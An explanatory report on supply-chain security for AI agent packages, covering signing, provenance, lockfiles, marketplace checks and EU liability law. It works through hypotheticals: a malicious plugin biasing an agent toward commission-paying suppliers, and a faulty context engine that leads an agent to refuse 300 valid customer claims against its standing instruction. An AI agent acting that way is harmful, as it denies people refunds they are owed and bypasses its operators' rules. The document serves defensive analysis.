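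Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces the risk of stolen keys because the author has no long-lived key to lose. The author logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. A thief who takes over the account can still sign, but the author can search the log for signatures made by someone else.

### From the author to the running agent

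When Fernhill uploads Recall, ClawHub checks that Fernhill's access token may publish for the account @fernhill and that the package name starts with the same handle, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. This stops outsiders from publishing under that name, but it doesn't prove that the account belongs to the real Fernhill. OpenClaw's *CLI* explains that any signed-in user can create an organisation's account if the handle is free. If a stranger had registered @fernhill first, Fernhill would have had to file a claim with public proof.

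Tokens can also leak. With ClawHub's trusted publishing, GitHub confirms which repository and automated workflow sent an upload, so Fernhill doesn't have to keep a long-lived token in the repository. The first release and any release that starts from a Git tag still need the ordinary method, so a stolen token would remain useful.

ClawHub asks plugin authors for the repository and exact commit their package came from. Its publishing tool can fill these in, but the author can override them, so the entry may be only the author's claim. For skills, OpenClaw's *HTTP API* lists provenance as "unavailable" unless ClawHub itself found the commit on GitHub and stored it. OpenClaw was less careful in a blog post, which describes the origin on every skill's summary card as verified by ClawHub.

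Even if the commit is confirmed, the company may run code that isn't in it. Recall is written in TypeScript, and ClawHub requires the compiled JavaScript in the upload. Fernhill could have added something before compiling the code, and a reviewer who read only the source on GitHub would not see it.

A build record closes this gap. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the build service records which source it used, how it built the package and the fingerprint of the result. At the higher levels, a hosted service signs the record and keeps the signing key away from the developer's build steps. The company could then connect Recall's package to a commit, but it would still have to check whether that commit's code was safe. Under its publishing rules, ClawHub does not ask for such a record.

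ClawHub scans the exact archive that Fernhill uploaded and holds it back until the checks pass. The archive's fingerprint lets the company confirm that it received the same file. But ClawHub supplies both the file and the fingerprint, so an attacker who controlled ClawHub could replace both. A signature from Fernhill would be evidence independent of ClawHub. As of June 2026, ClawHub did not require one even for skills, and OpenClaw described a missing signature as informational.

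None of this helps if the installer skips the comparison, as the coding agents affected by Plugin4Shell did. OpenClaw had a similar fault. Versions before 2026.4.8 did not enforce integrity checks on downloaded plugin archives, according to *CVE-2026-42428 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Current versions check the fingerprint of any plugin published in ClawHub's newer archive format and use a separate legacy check for older plugin releases.

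Finally, Recall will change, and if the company installed it without naming a version, OpenClaw moves to newer releases whenever somebody runs the update command. Pinning the plugin to an exact version, such as 1.2.3, prevents this. Naming a tag such as "beta" does not, because Fernhill can move the tag to a different release. OpenClaw recommends pinning but doesn't make it the default, perhaps because a pin also blocks security fixes until somebody reviews the next release.

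### Lockfiles and signed folders

A lockfile pins every package a project has installed. It records each package's source and version or fingerprint, so a colleague who sets up the same project can get the same packages.

How much a lockfile protects depends on what it records. The skills.sh installer keeps one for each project. The examples in its April 2026 documentation, Skills CLI, include the repository's name and a SHA-256 hash of the skill's files, but no commit or signature. A colleague could tell from such a lockfile that a skill had changed, but not where to find the old version. The hash also excludes the node_modules folder, where JavaScript projects keep third-party libraries, so someone could alter a library there without changing the hash.

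OpenSSF Model Signing covers a whole folder with one signature by signing a list of the files' hashes. OpenSSF designed it for AI models, whose weights often fill many files. NVIDIA has begun to use it for the skills it publishes, in what it calls a public experiment. Signing the whole folder suits skills well because changing a paragraph of instructions can matter as much as changing a script.

However, NVIDIA's sample command for checking a signature includes an option to ignore unsigned files, so the check would still pass if somebody added a file to the folder after NVIDIA signed it. The signed instructions wouldn't refer to the new file, but an agent that searched the folder might open it. A company could leave the option out and deal with the extra files itself.

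### What Agent Plugins 1.0 requires

If Fernhill wants Recall to work with several agents, it can use Agent Plugins 1.0, a common package format. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel jointly published the standard on 6 August. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day.

The Agent Plugins specification requires a package's description file to state only the version of the standard and a name of up to 64 characters. The author, repository and package version are optional, and an agent must not reject a package because the author's email address is invalid. The format has no field for a fingerprint, a signature or a list of permissions. If Fernhill added a "permissions" field at the top level, a conforming agent would have to report and ignore it. Fernhill could put the same information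 in a section reserved for one agent, but other agents would ignore that section.

The standard includes security rules requiring that a package's files stay inside its folder and that connections to remote tool servers be encrypted. The specification states that the folder rule does not isolate the plugin's programs, which can still reach the rest of the computer if the agent allows it.

Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, explains on behalf of the steering committee that the standard leaves publisher identity, provenance, signatures and permissions to each agent's developer. There is a reasonable case for this, since agents ask for permission in different ways, and a separate signature can cover any folder, so the format doesn't need to include one. But the standard makes it easier to move a package from an agent with strict checks to one with weak checks,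 and the package contains no record of what the first agent required.

The format is of limited use for Recall because version 1.0 covers only skills and tool servers. Fernhill could offer Recall as a tool server that the agent consults, but the code that fills OpenClaw's memory slot would have to go in a folder specific to OpenClaw, whose contents the standard doesn't define. The same applies to context engines, so the standard largely leaves out the packages with the most control over an agent's reasoning.

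### How the marketplaces compare

ClawHub does considerably more than the standard requires, while skills.sh is mainly an index of other people's repositories.

| | Agent Plugins 1.0 | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Optional author field | Access token must match the publishing account | Owner of the listed GitHub repository |
| Integrity | No fingerprint or signature | Fingerprint checked on download | Hash in the installer's lockfile |
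| Permissions | No field | User accepts a community plugin's capabilities before installation | Installer shows risk levels from audits |
| Review | None | Automated scans before release | Automated audits by outside companies |

The table describes community packages. OpenClaw doesn't check the security records of official package releases, and it exempts verified first-party plugins from the capability review. A "Review" outcome on a community package's security record doesn't stop the installation.

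Gen, Socket and Snyk audit the skills on skills.sh, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* adds that a skill gets a new review when its content hash changes. skills.sh removes a skill only if it fails every audit, so one that fails two out of three can stay listed. However, Vercel hides skills flagged as malicious from search results. Users can also install some skills.sh entries through ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* explains that ClawHub then supplies an exact GitHub commit, which fixes the version more precisely than the repository name in the skills.sh lockfile, but labels the skill as not scanned.

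Marketplaces for coding agents are usually repositories with a catalogue file. SchemaStore, a public collection of file-format definitions, describes a plugin's version in Claude Code's catalogue as a number such as 1.2.3. This number is a label the plugin's author chooses. The commit pins discussed with Plugin4Shell are stronger than this label but optional. Microsoft's *Plugin Marketplace* for its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, pins every plugin to a specific version.

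Under OpenAI's *Versions*, nobody can edit a version of a skill once a developer has uploaded it to the company's API, but the developer can make a newer version the default. An application that relies on the default would then receive different instructions without any change to its own code.

Apache Magpie, a project of the Apache Software Foundation, treats its signed source release as canonical and marketplaces as a convenience. Its marketplace entries point to a Git tag, which the repository's owner can move, so the signed release is the better starting point for anyone who wants stronger evidence.

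### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists the parts of a program, including its libraries and their versions. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. Recent editions of both can also describe AI models and datasets, and a list that includes these is called an AI bill of materials. If attackers compromised a library that Recall uses, the company could search its lists for that library without opening every package.

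Skill authors rarely declare their dependencies, so a tool that built component lists from those declarations alone would produce mostly empty lists. Even a complete list wouldn't show what each component does.

NVIDIA's skill cards are a simpler version of the idea. Each card lists the skill's author, licence, dependencies, known limits and risks in machine-readable form. NVIDIA overstates what the cards can do when it writes that an agent can load the card with the skill, "so no manual auditing per install is required". Software can generate all the required fields, and although NVIDIA's process allows for a person to check them, a dishonest publisher could fill every field with false information and still sign the card with a valid signature.

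### A verified package can still do harm

Suppose Recall passes every check: Fernhill is a real firm, a build record ties the package to a public commit, the signature is valid and the company has pinned the version. Fernhill could still have written a plugin that favours suppliers who pay it a commission. The records would prove that Fernhill was responsible, which helps after the harm has happened.

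A trusted signer's checks may not catch the problem either. NVIDIA scans each skill with SkillSpector before signing it. When OpenClaw compared scan results for 67,453 ClawHub skills, SkillSpector had flagged 49% of them but only 14 of the 206 that ClawHub's final check classified as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206. This is not a fair comparison of the two tools, because SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and VirusTotal for known malware, and the final check had access to both results. Still, the assurance a signer's scan provides depends a great deal on which scanner the signer used.

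A pin doesn't cover remote services either, so if Recall relied on Fernhill's server to rank memories, Fernhill could change the ranking without changing the package. A signature on the package doesn't cover the data folder that Agent Plugins gives each plugin that runs a program. The specification recommends this folder for installed dependencies and generated code, which can arrive after the package does. The agent must keep the folder when the plugin is updated, and may keep it after the plugin is uninstalled.

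Recall's memory changes even if Fernhill does nothing. After six months, it might hold 4,000 entries, including an outdated bank account number from a supplier's PDF. If the company installed the same signed version on a second computer with an empty memory, the two agents might pay the same invoice into different accounts.

Provenance is still necessary because every other kind of evidence depends on it. A test of Recall's behaviour is of little use if the company can't connect the result to a particular package, and a warning about version 1.2.3 helps only people who know they have that version.

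### What a fuller record would list

A useful record for a reasoning component would also cover what influences its decisions while it runs. Existing documents supply some of this information. In the table, "proposal" marks items that none of the standards or marketplaces described above requires for agent packages.

| Item | What the record would contain for Recall | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Author, licence, dependencies and known limits | The details on a skill card | In use at NVIDIA |
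| Prompts | The exact text that tells a model what to save and how to use it | Proposal |
| Models and adapters | Names, versions and fingerprints of any weights | Bill-of-materials formats can hold this; requiring it is a proposal |
| Remote services | Each address, its owner and the data it receives | Agent Plugins lists tool-server addresses; the rest is a proposal |
| Memory format | The fields in each entry, including its source, and how to export or delete entries | Proposal |
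| Behavioural tests | The tasks, agent, model, number of runs and failures | NVIDIA plans quality scores; tests for broken rules are a proposal |

Some items would be hard to fill in accurately. If Recall uses a model that another company hosts, Fernhill can record the model's name but can't fingerprint its weights without access to them, and the host may change the model without renaming it. The record could at least give the date of the last test and state that the model may have changed since.

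Memory needs a record that grows with it. One established technique is a hash chain, in which the harness calculates a new fingerprint each time the agent saves an entry:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ eₜ)

Here eₜ is the new entry, hₜ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and ‖ joins the two. If Recall later altered or deleted an old entry, the stored entries would no longer produce the latest fingerprint. Signing each entry separately, as Srivastava and He suggested, would not reveal a deletion. The harness would have to keep the fingerprints where Recall could not access them and record legitimate deletions as new entries. Even then, the chain would show only that an entry was still in the store, not that Recall returned it when needed.

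## Who answers for a package: marketplace rules and law

A package can harm a company's customers even if the company has checked every signature and fingerprint on it. Who has to put that right depends on contracts, the marketplace's rules and the law.

In a hypothetical case, Lena, a volunteer, writes a free context engine called Condenser and publishes it on ClawHub. An online furniture shop has bought a customer-service agent from a software firm, which built it on OpenClaw. The shop installs Condenser to keep long conversations manageable. The agent may pay claims for damaged goods by itself, but the shop has told it to pass to staff any claim it would refuse. Lena then releases version 2.1, which writes shorter summaries that leave out this instruction. A technician at the shop installs the update, and over the next week the agent refuses 300 valid claims on its own.

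### What ClawHub checks before listing a package

ClawHub requires Lena to have an account and an access token, but not to prove who she is. It began scanning skills with VirusTotal in February 2026, a change Unit 42 attributes to the discovery of the early attacks. According to OpenClaw, the first version scanned each skill after its author had published it. ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign, put a warning label on those judged suspicious, and blocked downloads of those judged malicious. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw warned that the scans would miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

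ClawHub used to publish releases before checking them, but it now holds each one until the checks pass. Under OpenClaw's current publishing rules, a release never appears if the checks find malicious content, keep failing or time out. Authors also can't tag a skill with words such as "verified", "trusted" or "official".

The checks look mainly for mismatches. According to ClawHub's *Security Audits*, they compare a package's name, description and requested powers with its contents, and a powerful feature is acceptable if the author has disclosed it and it suits the package's purpose. Each package gets a risk level that reflects how much power it has and a status that indicates how users should react. The best status is "Pass", which ClawHub says is no guarantee of safety. Version 2.1 would probably get the same status as the previous version, because a context engine that writes shorter summaries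 still matches its description.

Lena hasn't broken ClawHub's rules either. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans fraud, covert monitoring, disguised installation commands, tools that spend money without clear human approval, and mass publishing of near-identical listings. It has no rule against careless summaries.

### Reports, removals and warnings to past users

Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, reports to ClawHub are for malicious or misleading listings. Users have to take flaws in a package's own code to its publisher, because ClawHub doesn't maintain other people's code. When the shop traces the refusals to Condenser, it therefore has to write to the plugin's publisher, Lena, who has no contract with the shop and may be on holiday.

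If a thief had taken over Lena's account and removed the instruction on purpose, the shop could report Condenser. The report alone wouldn't hide the package or block downloads, according to OpenClaw's May 2026 command reference. A moderator would have to act on it. This can leave a malicious package available for longer, but it also stops a competitor from taking Condenser down with a few false reports.

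Moderators can hide or remove a listing, block downloads, revoke the publisher's tokens and ban the account. OpenClaw doesn't promise to warn publishers before acting on obvious abuse. If a release is blocked, its publisher can download the scan results, fix the fault and upload a new version. Publishers can also appeal against a ban.

The moderation rules mention emailing publishers about blocked releases, but not notifying users who still have those releases installed. In OpenClaw's *Security*, ClawHub commits to public disclosure when users need to take action, for instance after a platform failure lets malicious content reach them. That commitment covers faults in ClawHub itself, so it wouldn't cover Lena's mistake.

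ClawHub could warn some users about a package they installed. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, ClawHub records which version a user installed, but only if the user is logged in and hasn't switched reporting off. It doesn't record uninstalls. A warning based on these records would miss some affected users and reach others who no longer had the package. skills.sh is even less able to send warnings, because it discards the identifiers behind its install counts after each hourly tally.

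A complete register of who runs which package would make it easy to warn users, but if it leaked, an attacker could see which companies ran a vulnerable version. Agents could avoid this problem by regularly downloading a list of withdrawn versions and checking their own packages against it. Firefox uses a blocklist of this kind for harmful browser extensions. Such a list would have helped the shop only after somebody had noticed the fault in version 2.1 and added that version.

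### Which rules are binding

ClawHub can enforce its rules only by controlling access to its site. The European Union has the most detailed relevant law, set out in three acts. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets security requirements for software and devices supplied commercially. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was at fault.

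| Text | Force | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| CRA, reporting duties | Binding | Since 11 September 2026 |
| CRA, most other duties | Binding | From 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Binding through each member state's own law | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Binding, mainly for high-risk systems | Not yet |
| European Commission's guidance on the CRA | Advice | Published 27 July 2026 |

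The Commission's guidance is more than 80 pages long. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding but that national authorities will probably consult it when they interpret the Act.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the volunteer

Lena is probably outside the CRA, because she gives Condenser away and makes no money from it. An open licence alone doesn't exempt her, though. The European Union may treat the supply as commercial if she charges more than her costs for technical support, uses Condenser to sell other services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising. She can accept donations if she doesn't intend to make a profit. If she sold the shop a profitable support contract, she could become a manufacturer under the Act, with the full set of duties from December 2027.

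Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the July guidance confirms this general exemption. Some uncertainty remains because the tests for donations and support are in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals aren't binding on their own. ds9a.nl's *EU CRA* objected to this before the EU adopted the Act, when the draft covered open source almost entirely in its recitals.

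The final Act has an article on open-source stewards, organisations that provide long-term support for free software that others intend to use commercially. According to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a steward must be a legal person, such as a foundation or company, so Lena can't be one. A foundation that maintained Condenser could be. It would have to document a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but stewards don't face administrative fines, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

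ClawHub is probably outside the main duties too. The European Union doesn't treat hosting software in an open repository as supplying it, unless the host distributes the software as part of a commercial activity. ClawHub doesn't allow paid skills, which supports its position. A marketplace that took a share of each sale would have a weaker case.

### The agent maker, the shop and incident reports

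The firm that sold the agent is a manufacturer under the CRA. If it had built Condenser into the agent, it would have had to check the component first, even though Condenser is free and Lena, its author, is exempt. The European Union suggests checks such as reviewing the component's update history, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities and running extra security tests. The firm would also have had to fix any vulnerability it found and, where appropriate, send Lena the fix.

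In the example, however, the shop added Condenser after buying the agent. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product can take on the manufacturer's duties. A change is substantial if the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it and the product may no longer meet the security requirements. The agent maker could hardly claim not to have foreseen a new context engine, since OpenClaw provides a slot for one. The shop also runs the agent on its own computers and supplies it to no one else, so it is probably just a user under the Act.

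The reporting duties apply to manufacturers, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours if attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability or there is a severe security incident. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, which ClawHub's rules do not require.

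Lena's honest mistake triggers none of these duties, because nobody has attacked anything. If a thief had published version 2.1, the agent maker would have to report the incident only if it seriously affected the security of the maker's own product. It's unclear whether a plugin chosen by the customer would count. The duty to report would be clearer if attackers exploited a flaw in the agent's own installer, as Plugin4Shell could have allowed.

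### Article 25 of the AI Act

Article 25 covers two situations that resemble the case. First, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, takes over the duties of the system's provider. Second, the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish a component under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

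Neither rule is likely to apply to the shop, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is entitled to public benefits but not handling claims for damaged furniture. If a benefits office installed Condenser in an agent that decided benefits claims, the office would have to ask whether it had substantially modified the system and become its provider. Lena still wouldn't owe the office a written agreement, provided her licence qualified. To qualify, a licence must leave users free to access, use, modify and redistribute the software, according to the wording collected in Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on FOSS* (2024).

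The exemption protects volunteers from paperwork, but the benefits office then has to find out for itself how Condenser decides what to leave out. If the office can't, its only safe option is not to use the package.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The new directive treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If the shop bought its agent in October, the 1985 directive still applies, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. The new directive's original wording was "after 9 December", which still appears in the European Parliament's summary. Because the old directive covers only products placed on the market before 9 December, neither would have covered a product released that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

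Even under the new EU directive, the 300 customers probably can't claim for their refused refunds. The directive limits compensation to losses from death or injury, from damage to property not used exclusively for work, or from the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It doesn't cover money that a customer loses because an agent made a bad decision. The shop can't claim either, because only natural persons have this right.

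The directive would matter if the mistake had physical consequences. Suppose one of the 300 customers had reported a cracked cot, the agent had refused the claim without telling anyone about the crack, and the cot had later collapsed and injured a child. The family could claim against the cot's manufacturer. They might also argue that the agent was defective, although a court would first have to accept that people are entitled to expect claims software to pass on such warnings.

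Lena wouldn't have to pay, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software too.

The agent maker would therefore be liable for a defect in Condenser if it had built the engine in, or had authorised or consented to its integration. According to a recital, making integration technically possible or recommending a brand isn't enough to count as consent. An agent maker that only left the slot open would have a good defence, but one that presented Condenser as part of its product wouldn't. It also couldn't argue that the fault arrived in a later update if that update was within its control.

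The shop is also unlikely to count as a manufacturer, for much the same reasons as under the CRA. On this reading, nobody in the chain would be strictly liable for Condenser itself. The family's best argument would be that the agent was defective because its maker should have foreseen that customers would replace the context engine, and should have kept their standing instructions out of the engine's reach. This argument is plausible because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the one in dispute, but the law's wording alone doesn't settle it.

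The rules on evidence would help the family. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the agent maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as records of how the agent built its summaries. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the agent was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. Discarding records is therefore a legal risk for the maker as well as a technical one. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely.

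ClawHub would rarely be liable. Under the directive, a platform can be responsible for a defective product if it lets consumers buy from traders, gives the impression that it or someone under its control supplies the product, and fails to name a responsible business in the EU within a month of a request. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires some online marketplaces to warn recent buyers about illegal products, but only when consumers bought them from traders. Neither rule protects a company that installs a volunteer's free plugin, as the shop did with Lena's, because the company isn't a consumer and the volunteer isn't a trader.

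### Who pays for the refused claims

The furniture shop almost certainly has to pay the 300 customers. Consumer law and their contracts with the shop give them a right to a repair or refund, whether a person or an agent read the claim. The directive doesn't change those rights.

A small-claims tribunal in Canada reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement-fare refunds. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies equally well to an agent that uses third-party packages.

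The shop could then try to recover its loss from the agent maker, but its chances depend on their contract. Many software contracts exclude liability for faults caused by add-ons the customer installed. Suing Lena would be harder, because open-source licences normally disclaim all warranties and a volunteer is unlikely to have the money. Whoever decides to install the package therefore bears most of the financial risk, even if they had no practical way to see the fault.

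### Government advice on agents

The United States has no federal equivalent of the CRA, so most of its guidance on this subject is voluntary. In its *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included third-party components among the risks and advised organisations to set policies for outside suppliers and plan for failures in those suppliers' systems. The shop would have benefited from such a plan, for example a way to restore the previous version of Condenser within an hour. Ignoring NIST's advice isn't illegal in itself, but a court might use the advice as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

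In February 2026, China's industry ministry warned that badly configured OpenClaw agents could expose users to attacks and data leaks, and advised organisations to review network exposure, identity checks and access controls. These measures would limit what a hijacked agent could do, but would not have helped the furniture shop, whose agent used only the access it was supposed to have.

### Open, reviewed and private catalogues

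The shop might have avoided the refusals if it had found Condenser in a different kind of catalogue. ClawHub mostly follows the open model, in which anyone may publish and moderators remove bad packages later, although it now also runs automated checks before release.

The best argument for open publishing is that nobody needs permission to contribute or to investigate. Lena could publish Condenser without a company, a lawyer or a fee. Outsiders could also download whole catalogues, which is how Koi exposed ClawHavoc and how academic researchers counted false alarms and traced dependencies. The drawback is that the first users of a bad package discover the problem when it harms them. Honest small developers also suffer, because each scandal makes users more suspicious of names they don't recognise.

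OpenAI reviews packages before listing them in the plugin directory for ChatGPT and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, a publisher must verify a personal or business identity and supply a privacy policy, terms of use, a support address and at least eight test cases, five showing what the plugin should do and three showing what it should decline to do. OpenAI stores a copy of the reviewed skills, and a developer who changes them must submit a new version.

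This model can stop a harmful package before it reaches anyone, and it gives users a named publisher to hold responsible. A reviewer would have checked version 2.1 but might still have approved it, because short tests written by the publisher would never have filled the context window and triggered a summary. OpenAI's directory accepts only skills and tool servers, so it would not have accepted Condenser anyway.

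Review also takes a lot of work. Reviewing each of the roughly 67,000 ClawHub skills in OpenClaw's scan comparison once, at half an hour each, would take about 34,000 hours, or roughly 19 years of one person's work, not counting updates. Publishers have to wait for review even when they are fixing a security fault. A volunteer may not want to verify their identity or write legal terms for a free tool, and a researcher who works under a pseudonym can't take part. The company that runs the catalogue also gains the power to keep out rivals.

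With a private catalogue, the shop would approve a small set of packages, keep its own copies and install nothing else. Its staff could test each update against the shop's rules, which neither ClawHub nor OpenAI knows. A long test conversation ending in a doubtful claim would have had a good chance of exposing the fault in version 2.1 before a customer encountered it.

This would take up the shop's staff time, because catching a rare fault can take hundreds of test runs, which it would have to repeat for every update. Large companies can spare the staff more easily than small ones. Security fixes arrive late if the tests take a week. Small developers have to win approval from one customer at a time, so companies will tend to choose packages from suppliers they already know. Outside researchers can't inspect a private catalogue, and a company that finds a bad package has little reason to tell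 anyone.

The shop can use different arrangements for different packages. A skill that formats invoices could come from an open marketplace if the agent can't use it to send data or spend money. A context engine or memory module affects every decision the agent makes, so the shop should approve each version itself and keep the previous one ready to restore.
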